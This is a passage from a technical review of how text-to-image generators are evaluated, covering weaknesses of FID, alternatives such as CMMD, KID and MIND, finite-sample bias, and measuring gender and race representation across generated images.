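Even with better features and careful resizing, the Fréchet distance is limited because it compares only means and covariances. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two pentagons on a plane, using the corners of one as the reference set and the corners of the other as the generated set. The pentagons are clearly different, but their corners have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance is 0. Precision and recall are also perfect, because the spheres used to compute them are large enough to contain points from the other set.

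The pentagons are a geometrical example, not a result about images, but the same thing can happen with people. Suppose that one feature tracks age perfectly, and that the two sets contain people of these ages:

| Age | Share of the search results | Share of the generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0% |
| 30 | 0% | 50% |
| 45 | 64% | 0% |
| 60 | 0% | 50% |
| 70 | 18% | 0% |

The average age is 45 and the standard deviation is 15 years in both sets, so the FID is 0. But the model never generates anyone aged 45, even though almost two thirds of the people in the search results are that age. Counting people by age group would reveal this difference.

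An exact zero is very unlikely with real pictures, because all 2,048 feature averages and the covariance of every pair of features would have to match between the two sets. A more realistic risk is that a gap like this adds so little to the score that larger differences in composition or background hide it.

### Replacing the formula or the features

CLIP Maximum Mean Discrepancy, or CMMD, replaces both. Jayasumana and colleagues proposed it in 2024. It uses features from CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images according to *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), and it doesn't fit bell curves to them. The quantity it estimates is:

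MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two reference pictures, and y and y′ are two generated pictures. The function k measures how similar two pictures' features are. It equals 1 when the features are identical and approaches 0 as they become less alike. If the two sets follow the same distribution, a reference picture is on average as similar to the generated pictures as to other reference pictures, and the terms cancel.

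This formula can detect the missing 45-year-olds. If k has a width of 10 years (k = exp(−d²/200) for an age difference of d years), MMD² is about 0.37 instead of 0. But the result depends on the width. With a width of 100 years, everyone counts as nearly the same age and MMD² drops below 0.000001. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to CMMD. With a badly chosen width, CMMD needs many more images to detect a difference.

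According to *M3-Score* (2026), CMMD's developers showed that FID can contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and even improve when images are distorted, whereas CMMD behaved consistently. Changing only the distance formula would not have been enough. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses a maximum mean discrepancy, as CMMD does, but calculates it from Inception features, as FID does. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected faces to minimise FID, KID fell by 87.5%, even though the faces looked no better.

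Another proposal keeps the Fréchet formula but takes the features from DINOv2, a network that learned from pictures without labels or captions. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) ranks generators by this score and reports how often people failed to tell each generator's pictures from real ones. StyleGAN2-ADA had a score of 306 and a human error rate of 39%. ResFlow, a much weaker generator, had a score of 1,301 and an error rate of 9%. The order of the models in between also mostly agreed with human judgement.

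DINOv2 features don't remove the influence of composition. When Lee and Kim repeated their comparison of Stable Diffusion and COCO with DINOv2, composition again best described the direction that contributed most to the distance, at 14.0%. Jia and colleagues argue more broadly that training for recognition teaches a network to ignore changes in texture and sharpness, even though viewers notice them, and that switching to CLIP or DINO features doesn't fix this.

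For social prompts, it matters most whether a replacement responds to perceived gender, race and age. The nearest evidence is Kabra and Balakrishnan's experiment, where the Fréchet distance with CLIP features responded to every trait and every blurred part of the face they studied, so they recommend CLIP over networks trained on ImageNet. This is encouraging for CMMD, which also uses CLIP features, but they didn't test CMMD's formula or DINOv2. A limited search found no test of either for sensitivity to perceived gender, race or age, though one may exist.

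Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could take photographs that people have labelled by gender, race and age, build sets with known shares (half women, 30% women and so on), and record how each score changes. The researcher would also need to repeat this within groups, because a score might respond strongly to age among men and hardly at all among women. A study that used such a score would miss the kind of disparity it was meant to detect.

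### When developers train on the score

So far, FID has been used to evaluate finished models. Yang and colleagues used it as a training target. This is difficult because computing FID requires tens of thousands of pictures, while a model normally learns from a much smaller batch at each step. They kept running averages of the features from recent pictures, computed FID from those averages, and adjusted the model using only the current batch of 1,024 pictures.

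Researchers trained the same ImageNet generator with different features and scored each version using ordinary FID and their own ratio, averaged over six networks. Real validation photographs score 1 on this averaged ratio.

| Pictures | FID | Average ratio over six networks |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Generator before the extra training | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Trained on Inception features | 0.81 | 10.81 |
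| Trained on DINOv2 features | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| Trained on features from SigLIP, a network that learned from captioned pictures | 7.71 | 5.85 |

Training on Inception features gave a lower FID than the 1.68 that real photographs get, but hardly reduced the average ratio. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled the FID but produced pictures with better-formed objects. Several earlier generators also scored below 1.68 without this kind of training. In the team's preference study, people still chose real photographs more often than pictures from the strongest generator tested.

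Gao, Zhou and colleagues (August 2026) showed in *AdvFD* that training on the score can make pictures worse. Without changing the generator, they searched for a single noise pattern that would lower its FID when added to every picture. The noise was plainly visible, but FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. In a separate experiment, they continued training another generator on Inception features from step 50,000 to step 75,000. Its distance from the real photographs fell by 29.4% when measured with Inception features but rose by 8.5% when measured with CLIP features. They call this "Fréchet hacking" and propose training another network alongside the generator to find the differences that the fixed features miss.

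Yang and colleagues' method appeared in 2026, so it can't have affected DALL-E 2 or the first Stable Diffusion, but it could affect a new study that uses current models. If a developer has trained a model on Inception features, its pictures may also score better against search results for reasons that viewers can't see or would dislike. A researcher could guard against this by asking how the developer trained the model, and by checking whether the scores for pictures of women and men differ in the same way when calculated with features not used in training.

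## How many images a reliable score needs

Developers usually compute FID from 10,000 or 50,000 generated images. Naik and Nushi had 250 for each gendered prompt. An FID computed from few images is too high on average, even if the features suit the task and the researcher processed every file correctly. Statisticians call this average error finite-sample bias.

The bias arises because FID squares differences. Even if a generator's pictures followed the same distribution as the reference images, the average of any feature in a set of 250 pictures would still be slightly off by chance. An average that is too low raises the score just as much as one that is too high, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

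Most of the bias comes from the covariance. Even if the features are uncorrelated, a finite set of pictures will show small correlations between them by chance. If two features each have a variance of 1, a small correlation ρ between them adds about ρ²/2 to the score, and with n pictures the average of ρ² is about 1/n. With 50,000 pictures, each pair of features adds only about 0.00001, but the 2,096,128 pairs together add about 21.

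### Why 250 images cannot determine the covariance

The features of 250 pictures can vary in at most 249 independent directions, just as two points always lie on a line and three on a plane. Their covariance matrix therefore has a rank of at most 249. In at least 1,799 of the 2,048 feature directions, the measured variance is zero, however varied the generator's pictures are.

An idealised case shows how much this matters. The two distributions are identical, the reference is known exactly, and all 2,048 features are independent with a variance of 1. The true FID is zero. The total variance is 2,048, and a set of 250 pictures gets this total right on average, but squeezes it into 249 directions. If those directions share it equally, each has a variance of about 8.2 and a standard deviation of 2.868, where the reference has 1. Adding up the squared differences in standard deviation gives:

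1,799 × (1 − 0)² + 249 × (2.868 − 1)² ≈ 1,799 + 869 = 2,668

That is about 130% of the total variance, for a perfect generator. With d features and n pictures, the general formula is:

expected FID ≥ 2d − 2√((n − 1)d)

It is a minimum because unequal sharing raises the score, and so do the errors in the averages. With 50,000 pictures, the expected score is about d²/4n, the 21 points calculated above, or 1% of the total variance. (These scores assume a variance of 1 for every feature, so 2,668 isn't comparable with a published FID.)

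Real Inception features are correlated, which changes the size of the error. If all the variance lay in 50 equally important directions, 250 pictures would give an error of only about 5% of the total variance. The error is probably larger for real collections, which seem to vary in many more directions. Lee and Pak found effective ranks above 1,200 for both celebrity faces and ImageNet. The search results are also a sample, which adds to the error and roughly doubles it when both sets are large and equal in size.

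Scores for real images confirm that the problem is serious. *MorphGen* (2025), which presents a generator of cell microscopy images, compared sets of 16 real images with each other and got FID scores from 104 to 122. In one of the five experimental conditions, generated images scored better than a second set of real ones (113 against 120).

Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the bias, because the scores can agree closely and still all be too high. In *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026), FID between two sets of 10,000 real chest X-rays averaged 2.31 with a standard deviation of only 0.016, although the correct value was zero.

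### Equal numbers of images are not enough

If every score is too high, it may seem sufficient to use the same number of images each time and look only at the ranking. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that this can fail. For N generated images, they approximate the average score as:

FID(N) ≈ FID(∞) + K/N

FID computed from a limited number of images differs from FID(∞), the score with unlimited images, by an amount that depends on the generator. "Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and Where to Find Them" reports that, of two GANs with the same design, one scored better at one number of images and the other scored better at a different number. The paper advises never comparing generators using FID at a fixed number of images.

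Extending the idealised case shows how this happens. Each reference feature now has a standard deviation of 1.2. Generator A matches the reference perfectly, while generator B has the right averages but too little variety, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Generated images | Generator A (correct variety) | Generator B (too little variety) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 82 |
| 50,000 | about 30 | about 107 |
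| 250 | about 3,900 | about 3,300 |

With 250 images, the worse generator gets the better score, because chance errors are larger for a more varied set of images and here they outweigh the real difference between the generators. In a study of how models depict women and men, the score can therefore favor a model that repeatedly draws the same face.

Rankings from small sets can also be right. *ScaleErasure* (2026), which describes a way to remove unwanted concepts from an image generator, used 500 images per score to choose two settings. Recomputing all 16 scores with 10,000 images preserved the trends. But those scores compared versions of a single system, whose values of K were probably similar. Comparing female and male announcers changes both the generated pictures and the reference set, so the values of K may differ more.

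### Estimating the score with unlimited images

Chong and Forsyth's formula also suggests a correction. If FID falls along a straight line as 1/N shrinks, a researcher can compute it at several set sizes, fit the line and read off the FID where 1/N is zero. Chong and Forsyth used 15 set sizes between 5,000 and 50,000. As a test, they predicted scores for 100,000 images from a pool of 50,000, and the predictions were close to the measured values.

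The earlier scores for real CIFAR pictures provide a simple example. Chen got 24.3 with 2,000 pictures in each set and 1.99 with 25,000, so 1/N fell from 0.0005 to 0.00004. The line through these points has:

slope = (24.3 − 1.99) / (0.0005 − 0.00004) ≈ 48,500

value at zero = 1.99 − 48,500 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.05

The true answer is zero, so the correction works very well here. Nearly all of both scores came from the limited number of pictures.

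Extrapolating from a fitted line would work less well with 250 images. In the idealised case, the straight-line formula d²/4n predicts an error of 205% of the total variance at that size, but the actual error is roughly 130%. Because the error follows a curve at small sample sizes, a line fitted to scores for 100, 150 and 250 images would miss the true value.

Ziyun Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that, for bell-shaped distributions and a known reference, the bias of ordinary FID can be as large as a constant times d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of images. Doubling the number of features can therefore require four times as many images to keep this bias at the same level. They also showed that straight-line extrapolation can overshoot. In a simulation with 5,000 features, 100,000 samples and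 a true distance of 5, ordinary FID averaged 37.9 and the extrapolated score averaged −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance.

They propose two corrections, VALE and RTD. VALE extrapolates along a line or a curve and gives more weight to the more precise scores. RTD uses some images to roughly estimate the covariance, and the rest to estimate the remaining terms of the distance without bias. They tested both on seven ImageNet generators, using RTD scores from 300,000 images per generator as a stand-in for the true scores. The table shows the typical error with Inception features.

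| Images | Ordinary FID | Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation | VALE (curved) | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

VALE with 10,000 images was about as accurate as the older extrapolation with 50,000. RTD was the most accurate at 50,000 but failed badly at 10,000 because its covariance estimate was too rough.

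### Has anyone tested a correction on a few hundred images?

The smallest set that either Chong and Forsyth or Chen and colleagues used to extrapolate real FID scores has 5,000 images, 20 times the 250 that the 2023 study generated for a gendered prompt. If RTD used the same 60% of the images for its rough estimate, it would have only 150 images for 2,048 features.

One way around the problem is to use fewer features. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* also used a version of FID with 192 features from an earlier layer of the network. A set of 250 images can determine a covariance of that size, though not precisely. The team split 22,433 real X-rays at random 200 times for each set size. 95% of the scores fell between 0.008 and 0.039 with 1,000 images per set, and between 0.001 and 0.004 with 10,000. A gap smaller than these ranges could easily be chance. But the simpler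 features may not measure the same thing. In six test cases, rankings by this score and by a domain-specific FID had a correlation of 0.71, and six cases are too few to rule out a coincidence (p = 0.14).

Another option is to use a formula that doesn't need the covariance, as *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does. It picks a random direction in the feature space and records where each picture falls along it. It then pairs the pictures from the two sets by rank and averages the squared gaps, as in the example with one feature. It repeats this for up to 1,000 directions, averages the results and multiplies by about 6,000 to give scores of roughly the same size as FID.

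To compare MIND with FID, they measured how often two sets of real ImageNet pictures scored at least as far apart as a real set and a generated one. MIND separated the generated pictures from the real ones with 5,000 images per set, while FID needed more than 10,000. They also tried sets as small as 10 images when ranking five stages of a model's training. They recommend 5,000 images, and describe 1,000 or 2,000 as useful for quick checks during development. These results are encouraging, but they don't validate comparing women and men with 250 pictures each.

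MIND could also miss a narrow difference. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models in Science* that when two sets differ in only a few directions, most random directions are almost at right angles to the difference. A change in perceived age, for example, might affect few of the 2,048 dimensions and so barely alter the average.

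### Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) proposed Kernel Inception Distance (KID), the maximum mean discrepancy between Inception features, which has no finite-sample bias. The function that measures the similarity of two pictures is:

k(x, y) = (x · y / d + 1)³

Here x · y multiplies each feature of one picture by the matching feature of the other and adds up the products. KID then combines the average similarities as CMMD does.

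When calculating KID, the program never compares a picture with itself, because doing so would bias the score. As a simpler example, suppose a single feature has a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and we estimate the square of that average from two pictures. Squaring the average of the two values gives 0.5 on average, because the result includes each value multiplied by itself. Multiplying the first value by the second gives 0 on average, which is correct. Leaving out self-comparisons likewise makes KID right on average with 250 images, or even with 10.

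FID has no equally simple fix. Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no method of estimating FID is unbiased for every distribution. They also constructed a case with 2,048 features in which FID estimates consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples.

A single KID score can still be far from the true value, because it varies from one set of pictures to the next. It can even be negative when two sets are very similar. Chen found that KID is especially poor at detecting a change in variety. In simulations with 100 features and 100 samples per set, it detected the difference less than a quarter of the time when one set varied between 5% and 25% less than the other. Naik and Nushi suspected too little variety in the pictures of female announcers, so a small KID gap between women and men would be weak evidence that the model treats them alike.

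KID is still worth reporting for sets of 250 images. If generated images of women are further from the search results on both FID and KID, finite-sample bias is a less likely explanation. But both scores use the Inception features, so their agreement is not evidence that those features suit pictures of people.

### A gap of 237 against 164

DALL-E 2's images of female announcers scored 237 and its images of male announcers 164, presumably with 250 generated pictures each. Both scores are almost certainly higher than they would be with unlimited images. Even 512 real ImageNet photographs scored 58.6, and a smaller set would normally score higher. Part of the 164 therefore probably comes from the small sample and would remain even if the pictures of male announcers were perfect. Measuring how much would require the original images.

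Random variation seems unlikely to explain the whole 73-point gap. *MorphGen* reports swings of 10 to 15 points with just 16 images per set, and 250 images should give steadier scores. This is only indirect evidence, because *MorphGen*'s images show cells under a microscope, which are very different from images of announcers.

A difference in bias is harder to rule out, and it could make the measured gap too large or too small. If the female announcers are less varied, as Naik and Nushi suggest, their chance errors are probably smaller, and the true gap could exceed 73 points. If the search results for women are more varied, or there are fewer of them, the bias is probably larger for women and the true gap smaller. Without knowing the number and variety of the search images, we can't tell which effect was stronger.

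The scores show that, in their measured features, these generated images of female announcers were further from their search results than the images of male announcers were from theirs. They don't establish that women would still score worse with unlimited images, though this seems more likely than not. They are even weaker evidence of the size of the difference, so it would be a mistake to describe the pictures of women as 45% worse.

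### Checks for a new study

A researcher should use the same number of generated images for every prompt, and the same number of search images. The prompt with the fewest usable search results then sets the limit. This doesn't equalise the bias, but it removes one obvious cause of false gaps between scores. Reporting the scores for 100, 150, 200 and 250 images also helps. If images of women score worse at 100 but images of men score worse at 250, the ranking isn't reliable.

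Comparing search images with other search images estimates the floor. For sets of 250, the researcher needs 500 different search images per prompt, because splitting 250 images into two sets of 125 gives a score that is too high. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) used this method for microscope slides of tissue, with 25,000 images in each set. The Inception floor was 8.5, and the distance between slides from two different sources was about 16 times as large. If the floor is higher for women announcers than for men, the search results, rather than the model, may have caused the gap in their scores. Dividing each score by its floor doesn't fully correct for this, because the generated pictures can have a different bias from the search images.

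The simplest way to get error bars is to generate ten fresh batches of 250 pictures for each prompt and report how much the scores vary. The usual shortcut, the bootstrap, draws 250 pictures from the original 250 with replacement, so some repeat and only about 158 different pictures remain on average. This lowers the rank of the covariance and pushes the scores up, so a bootstrap interval for FID can be centred well above the original score. For search images, where fresh batches are hard to get, a researcher can draw smaller subsets without repeats. None of these error bars includes the bias.

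**Permutation tests.** These test whether two sets of pictures could have come from the same source. A program pools the pictures, shuffles the labels "generated" and "search", and recomputes the score many times. If B is the number of shuffles, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The test works with small sets because the shuffled scores have finite-sample bias too. Chen applied it to a new score, ZID, using 499 shuffles. Two sets of 512 real photographs gave p = 0.328, which is no evidence of a difference. Chen also made 512 pictures of visual noise whose Inception features nearly matched the reference mean and covariance. The noise had a better FID than real photographs (24.7 against 58.6), but its ZID was higher than every shuffled score.

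For announcers, this test would probably confirm only that generated pictures differ from search results, which is hardly in doubt. It wouldn't test whether the distance is larger for women than for men. Shuffling the labels "female" and "male" wouldn't test this either, because pictures of women and men can differ from each other while being equally far from their own search results. Repeated batches are a better way to compare the two distances.

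A study that tests 24 occupations at the usual 5% threshold has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no real differences exist. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.0021. A permutation test then needs at least 479 shuffles, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above this threshold.

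A single test across all occupations is a more powerful way to check whether models generally do worse on the less usual gender. For each occupation, the researcher subtracts the usual gender's score from the other gender's score, then averages these differences across occupations. A program then randomly reverses the signs of the differences thousands of times and counts how often the new average is at least as large as the real one. This assumes that, without a gender effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Finite-sample bias could violate that assumption if, for example, searches for female roofers and male nurses consistently return fewer usable pictures.

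## Other ways to measure representation and quality across groups

Counting the people in each group takes far fewer images than calculating FID. If 30% of 250 generated doctors are women, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, and a small sample doesn't make the estimate consistently too high or too low. Anyone can also check the result by recounting the images.

### Comparing a count with a target

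Choi and colleagues turned counts into a score called fairness discrepancy, which measures how far the groups' shares in the generated images are from their shares in a reference set:

f = √(sum over all groups of (reference share − generated share)²)

For each picture, a classifier estimates the probability that the person belongs to each group. A group's share is its average probability across all the pictures, so a picture that the classifier rates 60% likely to show a woman adds 0.6 to the count of women and 0.4 to the count of men.

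Suppose the reference set is half women and the generated set is 20% women. The shares of women and men are each off by 0.3, so f = √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. A generated set with 80% women would also score 0.42, so a study should report the shares as well. The scale also depends on the number of groups. If the target is equal shares and everyone belongs to one group, f is 0.71 with two groups and 0.91 with six.

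Jain and colleagues set the target to equal shares instead of deriving it from photographs. The target can also come from image search, which allows a comparison with search results without FID.

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compares over 16,000 images of 160 topics, generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, to 8,000 images from Google Image Search for the same prompts. People labelled what the images showed.

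For favourable descriptions of places, such as "a beautiful town", about 62% of Google's pictures showed Western places, 30% Asian and 8% Middle Eastern. Both models showed Western places in 99% of their pictures. With Google's shares as the target, Stable Diffusion's fairness discrepancy is about 0.48, mostly because it showed too many Western places and too few Asian ones.

The comparison for people is less precise. Porikli and Porikli compared positive prompts with negative ones and found much less racial bias in the search results than in the generated images, though the search results still favoured men for negative actions, traits and emotions. Readers can't calculate the size of either difference because the paper gives percentages for people in the generated images but not for those in the search results. In Stable Diffusion's images, 70% of people in high-income jobs were white,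 compared with 43% in low-income jobs. The figures for Flux-1 were 96% and 88%.

They also discarded distorted and nonsensical images before the analysis. If a model distorts one group more often than another, discarding these images hides the difference in quality and changes the shares.

### When the classifier is wrong

Labelling thousands of pictures by hand is slow, so most studies use a classifier. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, worked out how its errors affect the count. If p is the true share of women, and the classifier is right for a fraction a of women and b of men, then on average:

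measured share of women = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

A gender classifier's count of women in a set of images includes the women it labels correctly and the men it labels as women. Its errors cancel out only if the set contains as many women labelled as men as men labelled as women.

AI models that identify gender in images are often more accurate for one gender than the other. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) used about 2,000 real photographs of faces to test AI models that answer questions about pictures. One of them, MMaDA-MixCoT, correctly identified 68.5% of women and 91.9% of men. With those error rates, a set of images that is half women would appear to be 38% women. Two other models in the test were more accurate for women, by 10 and 13 percentage points.

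A researcher who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (measured share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

For MMaDA-MixCoT, this correction turns the 38% back into 50%. Teo and colleagues built a fuller version and tested it on generated pictures that people had labelled. For faces from StyleGAN2, a classifier with about 97% accuracy misjudged the share of one gender by 4.98% of its true value, which would be about 3 percentage points if the true share were 60%. The correction reduced the error to 0.62%. Some published improvements in fairness were smaller than the uncorrected error, including a 2.35% improvement that Choi and colleagues reported for gender.

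Two studies tested common classifiers on generated pictures whose prompts specified the people's gender and race. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used 40,000 pictures from eight models. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used pictures of two to four people from two newer models.

| Test | FairFace, gender | DeepFace, gender | FairFace, race | DeepFace, race |
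|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* | 99% | 81% | 79–88% | 76–80% |
| *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* | over 99% | 93% | 95–96% | 88% |

The ranges for race in the first row depend on whether the test used five categories or four. Both tests treated the prompt as the correct answer, so if a model generated an image that didn't match the prompt, a correct classification counted as an error. Even so, FairFace looks reliable for perceived gender and clearly less reliable for race.

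DeepFace's weaker results matter for *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which used DeepFace to audit 8,100 pictures of people in different occupations. It labelled 76.4% of the pictures as showing men. The researchers argue that classifier error couldn't plausibly explain such a large imbalance, and one of them agreed with DeepFace on 48 of 50 pictures.

The correction formula supports them. If DeepFace were only 81% accurate on a set that was half women, and every mistake were a woman labelled as a man, it would correctly label about 63% of women. The corrected share of men in the audit would then be 62%, so the imbalance would be smaller than reported but still present. Results for single occupations are less certain, because each combination of model and occupation had a margin of error of 9.8 points before accounting for any classifier error.

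### Bias and quality in the same five models

Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, measured bias and quality separately. They generated 21,140 pictures with five models, using English and German prompts for 151 occupations, and labelled the faces with FairFace.

They measured bias by mean absolute deviation, the average gap between each group's share and an equal share. An 80/20 gender split gives 0.3, and the maximum for two genders is 0.5. DALL-E 3 had the lowest gender score, 0.195, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.381. DALL-E 3 drew women and men equally often overall, but the total can be equal even when individual jobs are skewed in opposite directions.

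Some of the 0.195 may also be due to chance, because there were only four pictures per prompt. If Klassert and colleagues calculated the deviation separately for each prompt, a model that drew one person per picture, equally likely to be a man or a woman, would still average about 0.19, because four pictures often split three to one.

DALL-E 3 also had the lowest deviation for ethnicity. To measure quality, the team computed FID against Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), the collection of face photographs used in several earlier experiments. They also asked website visitors to compare pictures from two models at a time and vote on bias and image quality.

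| Model | White faces, English prompts | Rank in votes on bias | Rank in votes on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 1 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 3 | 3 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 2 | 2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 4 | 1 |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 5 | 4 |

The votes on bias roughly follow the share of white faces, while the votes on quality put the models in a very different order. A single bias ranking also isn't enough, because a model can be balanced by gender but not by race. FLUX.1-dev's gender split was almost even for the simplest English prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an accountant", but its faces were overwhelmingly white.

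DALL-E 3 had the best FID (77.3) and FLUX.1-dev the third best (81.0), while the worst model scored 105.8. Voters ranked FLUX.1-dev first for quality and DALL-E 3 last. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored highest on MagFace, which measures how suitable a face is for automatic recognition. The exact order of the voters' ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 459 comparisons between pairs of models, but the gap between DALL-E 3's FID rank and its rank among voters is large.

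DALL-E 3 had the best FID, but probably not because it was the least biased. About 69% of the people in the reference set, FFHQ, are white, compared with 43% in DALL-E 3's images and 70% in Midjourney's, so DALL-E 3's racial mix was further from the reference. Jain and colleagues found FID scores of 12 to 60 between racial groups, which suggests that this difference would have worsened DALL-E 3's score by roughly 1 to 4 points.

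### FID for each group

Another approach is to compute FID separately for each group. Perera and Patel (2023) did this for gender, race and age in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*. They trained diffusion models (the type that includes Stable Diffusion) and GANs on sets of 300 to 10,000 face photographs, balanced for the trait they were studying. The models generated faces without a text prompt, and a classifier sorted the faces into groups.

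| Training photographs | Diffusion model, men / women | GAN, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from FFHQ | 72.7 / 66.3 | 105.3 / 114.1 |
| 10,000 from FFHQ | 39.3 / 44.8 | 17.9 / 18.7 |
| 300 from FairFace | 55.2 / 60.3 | 124.9 / 115.5 |
| 10,000 from FairFace | 48.1 / 49.1 | 19.3 / 19.2 |

Neither gender consistently scored better, and the result depended on which photographs were used, how many there were, and the type of model. Results by race also varied. With 5,000 training photographs, the diffusion model scored 90.9 for white faces and 105.9 for Black faces, but with 10,000 the scores were 96.6 and 88.7. A gap found in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model has the same gap.

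Some of the good scores were also misleading. On FairFace, the diffusion model trained on 300 photographs had a better FID for both genders than the one trained on 5,000. Perera and Patel suggest that the model trained on 300 was copying its training photographs, which improves FID. Similarly, in a comparison with image search, a text-to-image model could have a better FID for men because it has memorised more of the stock photographs that a search returns for "male doctor" than for "female doctor".

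Differences in set size can also distort comparisons between groups. Perera and Patel generated as many faces as there were training photographs, then divided them by gender and age. With 10,000 faces, each gender had about 5,000, but each of the seven age groups had only about 1,400. The GAN's scores were about 18 for the two genders and 30 to 44 for the age groups, and finite-sample bias probably explains much of that difference. The GANs also generated too few people aged 11 to 20 or over 60. Unless a researcher uses the same number of images for each group, a group that the model rarely generates can get a worse quality score simply because it has fewer images.

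### Changing the reference set

In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) computed FID against 5,000 celebrity photographs with equal shares of the groups they wanted to balance. They also reported fairness discrepancy, which they measured with a different classifier from the one that supplied labels for their method.

Their method steers a whole batch of pictures towards a target share as the model generates them. It doesn't fix each person's gender in advance, so the pictures that change are mostly those the model could easily have drawn either way. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "a photo of a doctor":

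| Method | Fairness discrepancy for gender | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.355 | 70.1 |
| Fair Diffusion, which adds demographic instructions | 0.035 | 74.4 |
| ITI-Gen, which learns additions to the prompt from example pictures | 0.072 | 67.8 |
| Steering the whole batch | 0.015 | 67.4 |

A fairness discrepancy of 0.355 corresponds to a split of about 75/25, and 0.015 to about 51/49. The change is obvious in the counts, but FID fell by less than three points. Fair Diffusion also came close to an equal split, but its FID got worse.

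Balancing the reference set removes the penalty for showing an equal mix of groups, but clothing and composition still affect the score. The reference photographs for doctors appear to be the same celebrity faces, so realistic pictures of people in scrubs could score badly.

A good score does not guarantee good pictures. In a test on generated faces, a method that edits the model's internal representation had the best fairness discrepancy for gender (0.001) and the best FID (37.4, against 54.6 with no change). Yet Parihar and colleagues saw artefacts in its pictures that were absent from those made with their own method, which had an FID of 50.3.

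Jain and colleagues' experiment with small pictures of animals and vehicles separates improvement in representation from improvement in quality. Their rebalanced generator had almost the same fairness discrepancy as one trained on the full balanced collection (0.028 and 0.029), but its FID score against that collection was 6.32, compared with 4.36 for the other generator. Since the two generators' group shares matched, the difference in FID had to come from something else about the pictures.

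Balanced sets are also hard to build for several traits at once. When Parihar and colleagues balanced combinations of gender, race and glasses, too few photographs remained, so they computed FID against the original, unbalanced collection.

A researcher could instead keep every search result and give more weight to the rarer group. But if 25 of 250 pictures show women and are weighted to count for half of the total, the full set is only about as informative as 90 equally weighted pictures, because half of the weight falls on the same 25 photographs.

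### Ratings by the people depicted

An image can show the right group and contain no visual errors, yet still portray the group in a way its members dislike. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers tried to measure this with three organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for little people in the United States.

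Each organisation had already chosen and described 400 photographs that showed its members as they wished to be seen. The Kenyan blindness organisation wants pictures to show braille displays correctly, but also to show blind people in schools and careers, because many people assume that educating them is pointless.

The researchers turned 100 of the descriptions into prompts, ran each through three image generators, and asked a designated leader from the community to rate the 300 pictures from 1 to 5. They then trained an AI model for each community, called a community scorer, to predict its leader's ratings.

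The scorers were tested on 90 to 120 new pictures per community. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

| Community | Community scorer | LLaVAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Little people, United States | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

LLaVAScore and CLIPScore are general measures of how well a picture matches its prompt. The community scorers did better than both, but their advantage over LLaVAScore wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.50 means the scorer put 75% of pairs in the same order as the leader, and 0.22 means 61%.

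The scorers were more clearly useful as filters. Without community training, the same AI model let through 95–100% of the pictures that leaders had rated poor. The trained versions let through 20–50% of them and kept 69–90% of the good ones.

The design gives each community's leader a lot of authority. The researchers justify this by saying that each leader had first built agreement within the community, but one person's ratings can't show how much community members disagree. When the leader of the Kenyan blindness organisation rated some pictures again, the agreement between the two sets of ratings was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also removed pictures of deformed bodies before the leaders saw them, so the scorers may not detect such errors.

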